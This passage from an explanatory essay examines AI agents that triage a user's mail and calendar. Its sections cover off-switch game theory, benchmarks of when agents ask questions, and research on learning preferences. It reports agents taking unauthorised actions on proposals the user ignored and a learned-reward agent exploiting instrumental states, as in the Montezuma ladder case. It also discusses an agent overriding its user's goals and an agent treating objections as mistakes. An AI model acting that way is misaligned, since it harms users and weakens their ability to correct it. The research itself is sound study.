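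Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the agent is less certain and the human's choices follow the value of the action more closely. It is worth less when the agent is confident and the human often overrules it. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge.

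If an agent is nearly certain that it knows what Dana wants, and knows that she sometimes errs, it will treat her objections as mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a version of the off-switch problem in which the human first signals her preferences to the robot. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

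*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an agent with too much uncertainty defers so often that it is of little use, so developers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent creates most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the agent has more actions to choose from. The argument therefore depends on good probability estimates, which language models often lack. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are first of all a tool for analysis. He thought the methods then available could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for very advanced systems, but he expected the approach to help with simpler ones.

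Another objection is that the human in the off-switch game always answers. Friday's users often didn't, so its strategies needed delays and a point at which the agent took the decision back.

Asking too many questions can also make the user less likely to answer later ones. Suppose the agent asks Dana five questions a day like the one about the budget meeting, and she answers 80% of them in time. Each saves her 0.8 × 14 − 4, or 7.2 minutes, for a total of 36. If the agent asks twenty a day and she gets tired of them and answers only 25%, each question loses her half a minute, or 10 minutes in all. An agent that values each question separately ignores this effect.

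### Do language models ask at the right moments?

An agent can ask fewer questions by remembering the user's answers. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built to invite speakers to a seminar series by email, following written rules such as when to send a reminder. If a speaker raises something that no rule covers, such as a request to present over Zoom, the assistant stops and asks the organiser, then stores the answer as a new rule.

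One test measured how well the language model GPT-4o could recognise such cases in 100 messages. It was right 79% of the time with only an instruction, 88% with examples, and 93% when it was also given the existing rules, which showed what the user had already decided. These figures don't separate failures to ask from needless questions, which can have very different consequences.

Ten people then used DoubleAgents with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8. Their comfort with letting it both draft and send emails rose from about 3 to 4.3, but did not rise significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant said these emails usually fall outside the plan or the rules. Two organisers also used DoubleAgents to invite 27 real speakers across three events. They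 approved every action, so these trials don't show how well it would have chosen when to act alone.

An agent can safely act on a remembered answer only if it also remembers whether the user agreed to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 160 scenarios in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without consulting the user, who either accepts or moves on without responding. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it only if the user accepted the offer; otherwise it should ask.

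The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the agent did both, so an agent that always acts or always asks can't score well. They combined four lighter models, including GPT-5.4-mini, with several memory systems, and the best combinations got 23% of pairs right. With access to the full conversation, scores were only 3% to 14%. One reason for the failures appeared in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. They had recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user.

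Most of the models did better when told whether the user had accepted each proposal. DeepSeek's score rose from 7% to 41% in the main test, and reached 73% in a separate test with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Chen and colleagues also built an add-on that records agreements and checks the record before consequential actions. With one memory system, the add-on raised the score of Qwen, another of the models, from 21% to 51% and cut unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%.

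Real conversations are less clear-cut than these scenarios. In a collection of real chats, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41% of assistants' proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24%. The agents they tested responded to both cases in much the same way. An agent that waits for an explicit "yes" will ask about many things the user thinks she has already settled.

Stronger models also ask poorly chosen questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On tasks that involved finding information, where users most often left requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned something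 the user had left out.

The agents responded to explicit instructions about asking. On tasks that required an action, they asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. This suggests that a standing instruction such as "check with me before you move a meeting" would make a triage agent ask much more often, though it would still take some actions without checking.

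The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* also gave unreliable answers. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four users named 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. Across the test, 9% of answers conflicted with the task, and agents that received a conflicting answer scored about half as well as the others.

Other tests distinguish the reasons for asking. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that an agent can find in the user's history from those that only the user knows, so it can count needless questions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) distinguishes asking for a missing fact from asking for permission. Dana's agent may know when she is free on Thursday but still need her consent to move the meeting.

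Training can improve these judgements. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives models programming and database tasks that each lack three to five pieces of information. Its score rewards questions that fill a gap and penalises unnecessary ones. Models trained with a reward based on this score found more of the gaps, asked fewer needless questions and completed more tasks. A penalty for needless questions is a start, but whether an agent should interrupt Dana also depends on what she is doing and how much harm a mistake would cause.

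A test can also make asking look easier than it is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studies when to ask during long tasks. In some of its experiments, the model was warned that information might be missing, and a simulated user supplied it whenever the model asked. A model can do well under those conditions without having to consider that nobody may answer. Friday had to consider that when it cancelled the weekly research meeting.

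## How deep a model of the user's preferences must go

When nobody answers its question, an agent has to act on what it already knows about Dana's preferences. That knowledge can have four depths: rules she has stated, a prediction of what she would do with each message, her instrumental preferences (things she wants for what they lead to), and her terminal preferences (things she wants for their own sake).

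### One request at four depths

Dana's manager asks to meet with her for an hour next Tuesday at ten. Dana has told the agent to decline meetings on Tuesday mornings, but she accepted nine of her manager's last ten requests for that time. She keeps the mornings free to write a grant application, which is due at noon that Tuesday. She wants the grant because it would pay for an assistant, and she would rather spend her evenings with her daughter than at her desk.

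| What the agent represents | What it concludes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rules | She takes no meetings on Tuesday mornings | Declines |
| Predicted behaviour | She nearly always says yes to her manager | Accepts |
| Instrumental preferences | She needs this morning to finish the application | Proposes the afternoon |
| Terminal preferences | The grant would involve so much travel that she would lose more evenings than she gained | Accepts, and stops protecting time for the application |

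Dana would probably have proposed the afternoon herself. An agent that follows the rule turns her manager away without offering another time, and one that follows the prediction takes up one of the last two hours before her deadline. Dana didn't ask the agent that reasons from her terminal preferences whether she should apply. It may be right about the travel, but if it has misjudged what she wants from life, it loses her the grant.

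The deeper models also need more evidence. Dana can state a rule in one sentence, and ten earlier requests are enough for a rough prediction. To learn why she keeps Tuesdays free, the agent has to connect her calendar with her correspondence about the grant. Her reasons for wanting the grant may not appear in her mail.

### The case for a shallow model

An agent with few actions can ignore most of the detail in a user's preferences. If it can only discard, defer or escalate a message, it just has to predict which of these the user would choose. The same policy can then serve users with very different values. Dana keeps Tuesday mornings free to write, while another user, Omar, keeps his free to visit his father in a care home. If their agents can only accept or decline meetings at that time, and both users would decline, the agents don't need to model their reasons.

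Users can also differ in how much time they lose when an agent wrongly discards a message. Suppose Dana loses 100 minutes and Omar loses 400, and the other figures are the same as in the earlier example. Dana's agent should discard a message when its chance of mattering is below 0.83%, and Omar's when it is below 0.14%. Both agents should send an alert above 6.25%. The fourfold difference therefore affects only messages with a chance between 0.14% and 0.83%. If Omar's agent used Dana's threshold for a message with a 0.5% chance, his expected loss would be 2 minutes instead of 0.7. Over a hundred such messages, his expected loss would be more than two extra hours.

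Measuring everything in minutes assumes that people are willing to trade their concerns off against each other. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the idea that AI systems should simply satisfy preferences, but they accept this assumption for narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Sorting newsletters is a similar decision. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a model of what someone wants in one context is unlikely to hold in others.

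People don't always want an assistant to use more of what it knows about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people judged answers to their own queries. Some of the answers drew on stored memories about them. The participants did not consistently prefer the memory-based answers, and they judged more aggressive personalisation less favourably. Automatic evaluators favoured the memory-based answers more often than the participants did, so a developer relying on them could overestimate the benefit of a detailed user model. The study tested written answers, though, in which a clumsy personal reference is easy to notice, whereas a triage agent can use what it knows about its user without mentioning it.

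### When past behaviour is a poor guide

A shallow model works as long as Dana's life stays roughly the same. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained patterns in what people engaged with online. In 77% of them, the person kept returning to the same category. In 8% a new interest was growing, and in 13% an old one was fading. Past behaviour is a good guide to the stable interests, but an agent that relies on it will be late to notice the growing and fading ones.

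An agent that relies only on which past messages mattered can be late to adjust when the user changes jobs. Suppose Dana has received 200 sales pitches from suppliers and none mattered. A simple estimate, which adds one imaginary pitch that mattered and one that didn't, puts the chance that the next one matters at 1 in 202, or 0.5%, so the agent archives it. Then Dana moves to the purchasing department, where reading pitches is part of her work. If she saw the new pitches and they all mattered, one would be enough to move later pitches into her summary, and thirteen would be enough to trigger alerts. But the agent archives them, so its estimate doesn't change unless she goes looking for them. If the agent knew that she had ignored pitches because she had no say in what the company bought, it could adjust as soon as it read about her new job in her mail.

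A bereavement makes more of the agent's predictions wrong at once. After Dana's father dies, she gets letters from an undertaker, a solicitor and his bank. They come from strangers and read like routine business mail. A florist sends her another Father's Day offer, the kind she used to open. She normally accepts her manager's invitations, but this week she wouldn't. Asking her would not help much, because she has little patience for questions and may not know what she wants.

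*HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants keep up with changing preferences, measured how often life events change several preferences at once. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated six preferences related to a planned event, once before it and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of those preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An agent that discarded its model of the user after every event would therefore usually lose information that was still accurate. However, the participants had planned their events, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of an unexpected event such as a sudden death.

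A sender who never mattered before can also become important. For example, a hospital might write to Dana because an old friend has named her as an emergency contact. She has never heard from the hospital and has no rule about it, but almost anyone would want to see this message. The agent therefore needs only general knowledge about people, which a language model can get from its training text. But a parish archive might also reply to a question Dana asked three years ago about her grandmother. Most people would ignore that email, and the agent will recognise its importance only if it knows about her family research.

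Storing more about the user helps only if the agent applies the right information. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes an agent that used a memory system called MemOS to sort four emails: an urgent note from Dani, an invitation to a loud networking event, a message about a client call that day, and a newsletter. The agent's digest had the right headings and a priority column, and it passed every procedural check. But the agent had relied on a stored preference that conflicted with what this user wanted, which reversed the priorities. It recommended automatically reassigning Dani's note and the client call, and scored zero on all three checks of whether it had understood the user.

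### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In these cases, the agent would do better if it knew why Dana wants things. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, discusses how far it should pursue that question. An ambitious learner works out a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them after her death, while a narrow learner works out the subgoals she is pursuing now. In Christiano's example, the narrow learner learns that he is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and wants to avoid inconveniencing anyone.

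The ambitious learner might spend months or years on goals very different from the user's own if it judged that those goals would serve her better. The narrow learner wouldn't, though it may correct errors that she would recognise as errors. The agent that offered Dana's manager the afternoon was a narrow learner, and the one that gave up on her grant was an ambitious one.

Christiano thinks the ambitious approach is very hard, because people are often unsure what they want and give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. In many such cases, he doubts there is a single answer. The narrow approach looks more manageable, but it may not be enough for machines that can make much better long-term plans than people.

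He expects it to go further than it first appears, partly because some instrumental goals, such as staying in effective control of one's own AI systems, are clear and widely shared. Whether Dana was applying for a grant or looking after her father, she would want to know which meetings an agent had declined in her name. A triage agent can therefore learn some of the most useful things about her without knowing her ultimate goals.

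Instrumental goals lapse when circumstances change. A person who values dollars would stop valuing them if nobody accepted them any more. Dana's free Tuesday mornings lose their purpose once she submits her application, but an agent that has learned only to protect them will keep declining meetings. She could correct it, but only after noticing the problem.

One reply is that people's priorities usually shift gradually, so the agent can carry on as before until it can ask. In the meantime, it can keep Dana's options open, for example by deferring a meeting request instead of declining it. But keeping options open mainly helps with goals the agent doesn't know about yet, so an agent that represents only her current subgoals may assign it no value. It would also struggle to judge whether a new commitment should replace her writing time, because it doesn't know what the writing was for.

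A human assistant has a rough idea of what the employer ultimately wants and uses it to interpret instructions and notice when they are out of date, without trying to run the employer's life. A triage agent could use Dana's terminal preferences in the same limited way, as evidence about what a free morning is for.

The agent's own actions can also change what the user wants. Dana might be happy for her agent to decline meetings without asking her until it turns away an important client. *Why Bother Me Again?* tests how well an assistant remembers a user's preferences about working with it. The test tracks 28 such preferences for each simulated user over four months, and five of them change, each because of a consequence of the assistant's actions.

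### Mistaking means for ends

An agent that tries to learn which things Dana wants for their own sake may still learn the wrong thing from her choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. Her choice doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or eats them only for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

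To study this mistake, Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward of a state from its value. The reward, r, is how good the state is in itself. The value, V\*, also counts the rewards that will follow if the agent acts as well as possible, measured relative to the long-run average. A learned reward, r̂, conflates the two if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the agent treats value as if it were reward. The constants c, which is positive, and k only rescale and shift the learned rewards, so they don't affect which behaviour gets the highest score.

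Their example has three states, which can stand for stages of Dana's work:

- The common state is an ordinary week, with a reward of 0.
- The instrumental goal is a week clear of meetings, with a reward of −1 because it annoys her colleagues.
- The terminal goal is a finished application, with a large reward, M.

The agent can try to move on or stay. From an ordinary week, moving on leads to a clear week with only a small probability, ε, because clear weeks are hard to arrange. From a clear week, moving on always leads to a finished application, after which Dana returns to ordinary weeks. The agent can also keep her in clear weeks indefinitely, but then she never finishes the application.

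Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends 15 of every 17 weeks in the common state, one in a clear week and one with a finished application. Its average weekly reward is (0 − 1 + 20)/17, or 1.12. If the common state is given a value of 0, a clear week has a value of 16.76 and a finished application 18.88. The clear week has a high value despite its negative reward because it leads straight to the finished application.

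With c = 1 and k = 0, the learned reward is −1 + 17.76β for a clear week and 20 − 1.12β for a finished application. An agent that stays in clear weeks collects the clear-week reward every week, while one that moves on collects both rewards once every 17 weeks on average.

| Degree of conflation, β | Learned reward per week if the agent stays | Learned reward per week if it moves on | Dana's true reward per week |
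|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | −1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 1.31 | −1.00 |

The conflation does no harm until β reaches about 0.126. Above that, the agent keeps Dana in clear weeks for ever, which is the worst possible outcome for her. If M is 100 and ε is 1/100, a β of about 0.02 is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

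Common methods of learning from people's choices can produce much more conflation than this. They assume that a person comparing two short sequences of events prefers the one with more reward, but people also consider where each sequence leads. If the agent learns from unlimited comparisons between single steps, and those comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε at 1/15, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.08. Longer sequences produce a mixture of reward and value.

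Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and other researchers trained an agent on rewards learned from people, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent could keep collecting reward there without finishing the level.

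Marklund and colleagues expect this problem when highly rewarding states are rare and the agent can often return to states that are valuable but unrewarding. Free mornings and empty inboxes are such states. An agent that concludes from Dana's habits that free mornings are good in themselves could keep creating them, and even decline the meeting at which her manager has to sign the application.

The proof covers only the three-state example, and the researchers think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. The proof also assumes an agent that plans ahead to maximize learned reward. An agent that copied Dana's past replies would not seek out free mornings like this, but it would keep declining meetings after she had submitted the application.

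In a game like chess, goals are easy to tell apart from means. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a player who wants to win and protects the queen only because that helps. For less clear-cut goals, the notes describe a method from Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). It assumes that people judge a sequence by the rewards in it plus the value they expect from its final state, and it estimates both from their choices. If people do choose this way, the agent can infer their goals even when their beliefs about the future are wrong. But the agent must separate goals from means very well, because even slightly conflating them can be enough to cause the failure.

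A triage agent could also watch what Dana does when the means no longer serves the end. If she accepts meetings on Tuesday mornings again after submitting the application, she probably wanted the mornings free for the grant. If she keeps them free, she has some other reason. The agent can learn this only if it shows her some of the requests instead of declining them all.

### Copying the user or following the role

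In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the writer Gwern Branwen proposes a much deeper user model. Each person would have a language model that emulates their personality, values and preferences and, among other jobs, screens all their messages. He recalls trying to phone his great-aunt, whose voicemail was always full. Phone scams were so common that she no longer trusted herself with calls, and her daughter screened everything for her. He expects AI-written scams to put most people in her position soon. Her arrangement also shows that crude screening can block genuine requests, since Gwern had one and got through only by calling the daughter.

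Gwern dismisses the memory features of current chatbots as short notes of simple facts, such as the city where the user lives. The agent he proposes would instead keep training on the user's emails, chats and corrections, so that the knowledge became part of the model. When unsure, it would ask the user, often at first and eventually only a few hard questions a day. He thinks people's differences in personality and moral values may amount to only a few thousand bits of information, so well-chosen questions could reveal them quickly. He also speculates that such an agent would be harder to trick, because it would read an instruction hidden in an email much as its user would.

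An emulation of Dana could recognise the parish archive's reply without an explicit list of her goals, because it would share her interest in her grandmother. Gwern has founded a startup based on the idea, but in the summer of 2026 he was still exploring a first prototype, trained on his own unusually large body of writing. He suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month at first. Dana's mailbox would provide much less evidence than his writing, and it would mostly show what she did, including things she regrets. If she usually leaves letters from her bank unopened, a faithful emulation would also leave them unopened.

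Gwern says the agent should produce what its user would produce, only better, and help her develop. To do this, it must know which of her habits she would want it to improve on, and it can't determine that from her past behaviour alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and those preferences change over time and conflict between contexts. Satisfying the preferences a user would have with better information doesn't help when her values change, because neither the old values nor the new ones have to be better informed. For example, Dana may care less about her career after her father's death, without having been wrong to care about it before.

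One proposal is that an assistant should follow the norms of its role, meaning the standards people would expect of a good assistant. It should admit when it is unsure what the user wants, and not assume that her preferences in one context apply in another. When a choice is hard, it should help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It should give weight to her values as well as her immediate requests, let those values change without manipulating them, and respect other people.

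For a triage agent, such norms could include showing the user any letter that looks legal or medical and telling her which meetings it has declined. An agent following them would show Dana the solicitor's letter and the hospital's message without needing a detailed model of her, and it would show her the bank's letters despite her habits. Respect for others would also be a reason not to decline the same colleague's request every week without explanation.

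Gwern objects to standards of this kind because someone other than the user sets them. He wants a personal agent free of outside rules such as terms of service, because they can serve the company that wrote them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, and they don't claim to have a definitive list. The two proposals would lead to different actions if Dana had cut off contact with her brother and he wrote to say that he was ill. An agent that emulated her might confidently predict that she would delete the message unread. An agent that followed the norms of an assistant would be more likely to tell her that he had written and let her decide whether to read it. Some users would be grateful, but others would feel that the agent had ignored a decision they had already made.

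Norms also leave many everyday choices open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, because no general standard can determine whether Dana would rather meet her manager on Tuesday afternoon or Wednesday morning.

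## What agents learn from a user's mail and calendar

Researchers have tried for more than thirty years to learn people's preferences from their mail and calendars. Their systems differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some infer what the user wants from her calendar entries, others from how quickly she opens a message, and others from which option she picks when the system offers several.

### Four early assistants

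Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Calendar Apprentice in *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994). The program suggested the length, place, day and time of each new meeting. The user accepted or changed the suggestion, and the program learned from the final calendar entry. Over about five user-years it produced several thousand rules, such as "meetings with this student last half an hour". Its accuracy dipped when a new semester changed users' routines. Its evidence was also limited, because a calendar entry records what the user agreed to, which may not be what she would have chosen.

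RADAR, also from Carnegie Mellon, read mail and helped with the tasks it found there. In *RADAR: A Personal Assistant that Learns to Reduce Email Overload* (2008), Michael Freed and colleagues tested it on volunteers who had to take over a conference organiser's work. People using the version that learned did better than people using the same system without learning, ordinary office software or a human assistant. But RADAR learned largely from how people did this job, and the volunteers were standing in for someone else. The test therefore shows that software can learn a job from examples, but it shows much less about whether software can learn what one person wants.

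Gmail's Priority Inbox learned which messages were important from what users ordinarily did with their mail. Douglas Aberdeen and colleagues at Google explained in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (2010) that the system estimated the chance that a user would act on a message, for example by opening or answering it, within a set time after delivery. It combined one model for all users with a small adjustment for each person, and users could correct it by hand. The researchers reported that it was about 80% accurate and that Google employees who used it spent about 6% less time on their mail. The method needs no effort from the user, but it treats any message she acts on quickly as important.

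*PTIME: Personalized Assistance for Calendaring* (2011), by Pauline Berry and colleagues, describes a calendar assistant built at SRI International. The user first stated some general preferences. For each request, the program then offered several possible schedules and learned from the one she picked. Her choice is more informative than an accepted suggestion because it also shows which options she passed over, but it can't show that she wanted something the program never offered.

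### One inbox and 231 messages

An agent's own records can't show how well it has learned, because the agent wrote them. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) describes this problem in Foyer, an agent that sorts one person's mail in Italian and English. Foyer had stored a type for every message, using keyword rules and an earlier language model. When the owner reviewed 231 messages, the stored type was right for 28% of them. Labelling every message an "update", the most common type, would have been right 57% of the time. Lucca had sampled evenly across the stored types, and weighting the messages to match the real inbox lowers the stored types' accuracy from 28% to 13%.

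Lucca then compared eleven systems on the same messages. Each had to sort a message into one of six types: request, update, offer, newsletter, spam or other. Most systems also had to judge whether it needed a reply, whether it needed action within 48 hours and whether the agent could ignore it as noise.

The simplest trained system was a word-count classifier. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a message, gives less weight to those that are common across messages, and uses logistic regression to turn the weighted counts into a probability for each type. The comparison also included three general language models and several typed decision models, a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

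The classifier identified 78.8% of the types correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best language model, Gemma 4 26B, and 72.7% for the best typed decision model, Jev. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than always answering "update".

The lead over Gemma is small enough to be due to chance. The classifier got 46 messages right that Gemma got wrong, and Gemma got 35 right that the classifier got wrong. The classifier's score averaged 77.1% over five ways of dividing up the messages. It never predicted the two rarest types, offers and spam, which had eight examples between them. Lucca concludes that the classifier had the highest score on every question, but no significant lead over the best hosted model on any of them.

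### What the classifier had that the models lacked

In each round of testing, the classifier trained on the owner's labels for about four-fifths of the messages, or 185, and then sorted the rest. The language models received a definition of each type but no examples of how the owner applied it.

The classifier learned, in part, who writes to the owner. Almost all the messages labelled "other" were ones the owner had sent, which the classifier, unlike the language models, could learn to recognise. When Lucca hid the sender, the classifier's accuracy on message type fell by four points. The rest of its performance came from the subject and body. Adding three labelled messages of each type to the prompt did not give the language models the same advantage, as Gemma's score barely changed.

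Two people who didn't know the owner's answers also labelled 60 of the messages. They agreed closely with the owner about message type, such as whether a message was a newsletter or a request. But the owner thought 18 of the 60 needed a reply, while each of the other two thought only five did. Their agreement with the owner on this question was barely better than chance. Personal knowledge therefore matters for judging whether someone would want to answer a message, because the text alone doesn't settle it.

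When Lucca scored the systems against either stranger's labels, the classifier no longer ranked first on urgency, replies, tasks and noise. Part of its advantage therefore came from learning the owner's habits, and a triage agent needs to learn Dana's habits too.

A user can also supply some of this knowledge in words. Foyer assigns messages to the owner's projects, and the language models did badly when given only the projects' names. In a larger set of messages, the typed decision model Nimble v4-max got 28% of the assignments right from names alone. When the owner added a one-line description of each project, it got 68% right, compared with 76% for the trained classifier. Writing the eighteen descriptions takes far less time than labelling hundreds of messages.

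### Can one inbox support the conclusion?

These results show only that, for this owner, about 200 labels were enough for a very simple classifier to match mid-sized language models. Another person's mail might contain more unusual requests, which would favour the language models, or more routine notices, which would favour the classifier. Lucca's comparison also left out the largest commercial models. The classifier's knowledge doesn't transfer between users, so a new user would have to label her own mail first.

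The labels may be biased towards the models' proposals, because the owner mostly confirmed or corrected these instead of labelling from scratch. In the first batch, the owner kept 110 of 115 proposed types. The owner may have agreed with them, or may have been reluctant to change answers that looked reasonable. The strangers' close agreement on message type reduces this concern for type labels, but strangers can't confirm which messages the owner thought needed a reply.

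Lucca later added 491 messages, and the classifier's lead over Gemma on message type grew to almost 14 points. But many of the new messages were chosen because the language models had probably misjudged them, and the reviewer saw the classifier's proposal first, so Lucca treats the larger lead as an upper limit. Nimble or Gemma had marked 118 messages in this batch as offers or spam, and only ten of them were. An agent that archived everything these models marked that way would have hidden many ordinary messages.

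### The most accurate system missed more

A triage agent's user cares more about what happens to her mail than about message types. Lucca therefore combined each system's answers into an action: draft a reply, create a task, ignore the message or do nothing. Of the 231 messages, 68 needed a reply or a task and 119 were noise.

| System | Types correct | Ignored, of 68 needing action | Noise left in the inbox, of 119 |
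|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 78.8% | 12 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 74.0% | 3 | 40 |
| Jev | 72.7% | 3 | 43 |
| Nimble v4-max | 70.1% | 8 | 19 |

The classifier filtered out nearly all the noise but also missed 18% of the messages that needed action. Gemma missed 4%, but most of the tasks it created were useless.

Which system is better depends on how much harm a missed message does. Lucca counted each useless task and each piece of noise left in the inbox as 1, and each useless draft as 0.5. If a missed message counts as 10, the total harm is 129.5 for the classifier and 99.5 for Gemma. If a missed message counts as less than 6.7, the classifier does better. In the figures invented for Dana, a wrong discard does 200 times as much harm as reading a line in the summary, so her agent should accept a lot of noise to avoid one.

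The classifier can also become more cautious without learning anything new. Lucca raised the probability it needed before calling a message noise to the level that minimised the total when a missed message counted as 10. It then ignored 7 of the 68 messages instead of 12, but left 33 pieces of noise in the inbox. Its total fell to 109.5, and the remaining difference from Gemma could easily be chance. The classifier had also marked a few messages both as noise and as needing a reply or a task. Showing these conflicts to the owner would have caught three of the original twelve missed messages, with five flagged messages to check.

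Knowing the sender helped too. From a single message, Gemma correctly classified the sender as a client, a supplier, a relative or something else in 60% of cases. When an address appeared more than once, looking up how the owner had labelled other mail from it gave the right answer 98.6% of the time, but only 63% of the messages came from such addresses. The "Thursday" message from the school's outside service would be among the other 37%. Lucca suggests that the agent should ask about a new sender instead of guessing.

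### Remembering the format and forgetting the person

Labels from one batch of mail cover a short period, but an agent that works for Dana for a year also has to remember what it learns and apply it when it is relevant. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, published in October 2026, tests this with fictional users, each followed through 25 sessions of work and everyday life. It distinguishes personal memory (the user's circumstances and preferences) from procedural memory (how the user wants things done). Of the 360 tasks in which the agent had to use software or produce a document, 303 needed both kinds of memory.

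The researchers tested one language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, with different memory systems. A session counted as a success if the agent scored at least 75% on each kind of memory it needed; sessions that only asked questions about the user had a similar test. When the researchers gave the model exactly the right memories, it succeeded in 86% of sessions. It succeeded in about 21% with the memory built into Claude Code, 14% with MemOS, and 41% with PraxisMem, a system the researchers trained for this purpose. These results suggest that the model could usually do the tasks when it had the right memories, and that finding them was the main difficulty.

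The perfectly formatted digest that sorted four emails wrongly came from this benchmark. The user had earlier said that she disliked loud networking events, wanted long, quiet stretches for drawing, and now lived with Dani, an old friend. When the agent searched its memory, MemOS returned twenty records. Three repeated the current request, two described the format of the digest, and one contained a preference for reassigning work automatically without considering relationships or workload. None identified Dani as the user's roommate or mentioned the quiet stretches.

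The agent followed the preference it had found. The formal checks could not catch the mistake because they covered things like the file name and the senders' addresses, which don't depend on who the user is.

Storing facts about the user separately from procedures made the problem worse. One system, DualMem, combined the two only when a task began. It completed about 85% of the required steps when a task needed just one kind of memory, but 78% when the user's circumstances determined which procedure applied. In a sample of failures from three systems, the agent had missed the link between two memories, or used a competing memory, in 60% of failures from early sessions and 73% of those from late ones.

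For most of these results, the test itself triggered the memory search. In a harder version, the agent had to decide when to search. With the more advanced memory systems, it searched in only 57% of sessions on average, and MemOS's success rate on tasks that used software fell from 19% to 8%. A triage agent has to make this decision for every message, because an email from Dani contains no instruction to look her up.

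The users are synthetic, and the researchers ran each system only once on the full test. Replacing Qwen3.7-Plus with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the success rate of OpenClaw, whose model manages its own memory, from 10% to 31% on eight of the users. The low scores are therefore a better guide to which mistakes are likely than to how often the latest agents make them.

### Completing a task is a different skill

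*EmailBench* (Singh et al., September 2026) gives an agent 206 explicit requests to carry out in a synthetic mailbox of 65 messages. In one task, the agent must create a "Projects" folder with three named subfolders and sort messages into them by keyword. An agent could do this perfectly without knowing anything else about the user.

The tasks do show how an agent could understand its user correctly and still fail her. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the eight models, passed eight of nine folder tasks but only two of twelve that involved changing the calendar. In one recorded attempt at inbox triage, the agent had to move automated messages first, then important ones, then the rest of the unread mail. It made 29 calls, created the same folders twice and ran out of rounds before finishing. It passed all six automatic checks and failed the task only because a language model acting as judge found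 the work incomplete.

The environment may have contributed to some failures. After an agent moved a message, searches still showed the mailbox in its original state, so the agent could not reliably check its own work. Some tasks needed tools that the models didn't have, or named a different user from the one whose mailbox the models could see. Singh and colleagues ran each model once and did not compare their judge with human graders.

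A high score on this test would therefore show that an agent can follow instructions about mail. A test of whether it has learned Dana's preferences has to omit some of them from the request and measure whether the agent still acts on them.

### Why preferences about time are harder to state

Dana can judge most messages, such as newsletters, one at a time, but the value of a free hour on her calendar depends on the hours around it. Suppose she can write only when she has two free hours in a row, so a two-hour stretch is worth 10 to her and a single hour is worth 2. She is free from nine to eleven on Monday and Tuesday, and two colleagues each want an hour-long meeting. If both meetings go on Monday, she keeps Tuesday's stretch, worth 10. If one goes on each day, she keeps two single hours, worth 4 in total. An agent that scores each hour separately would rate both schedules equally, because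 each leaves her two free hours.

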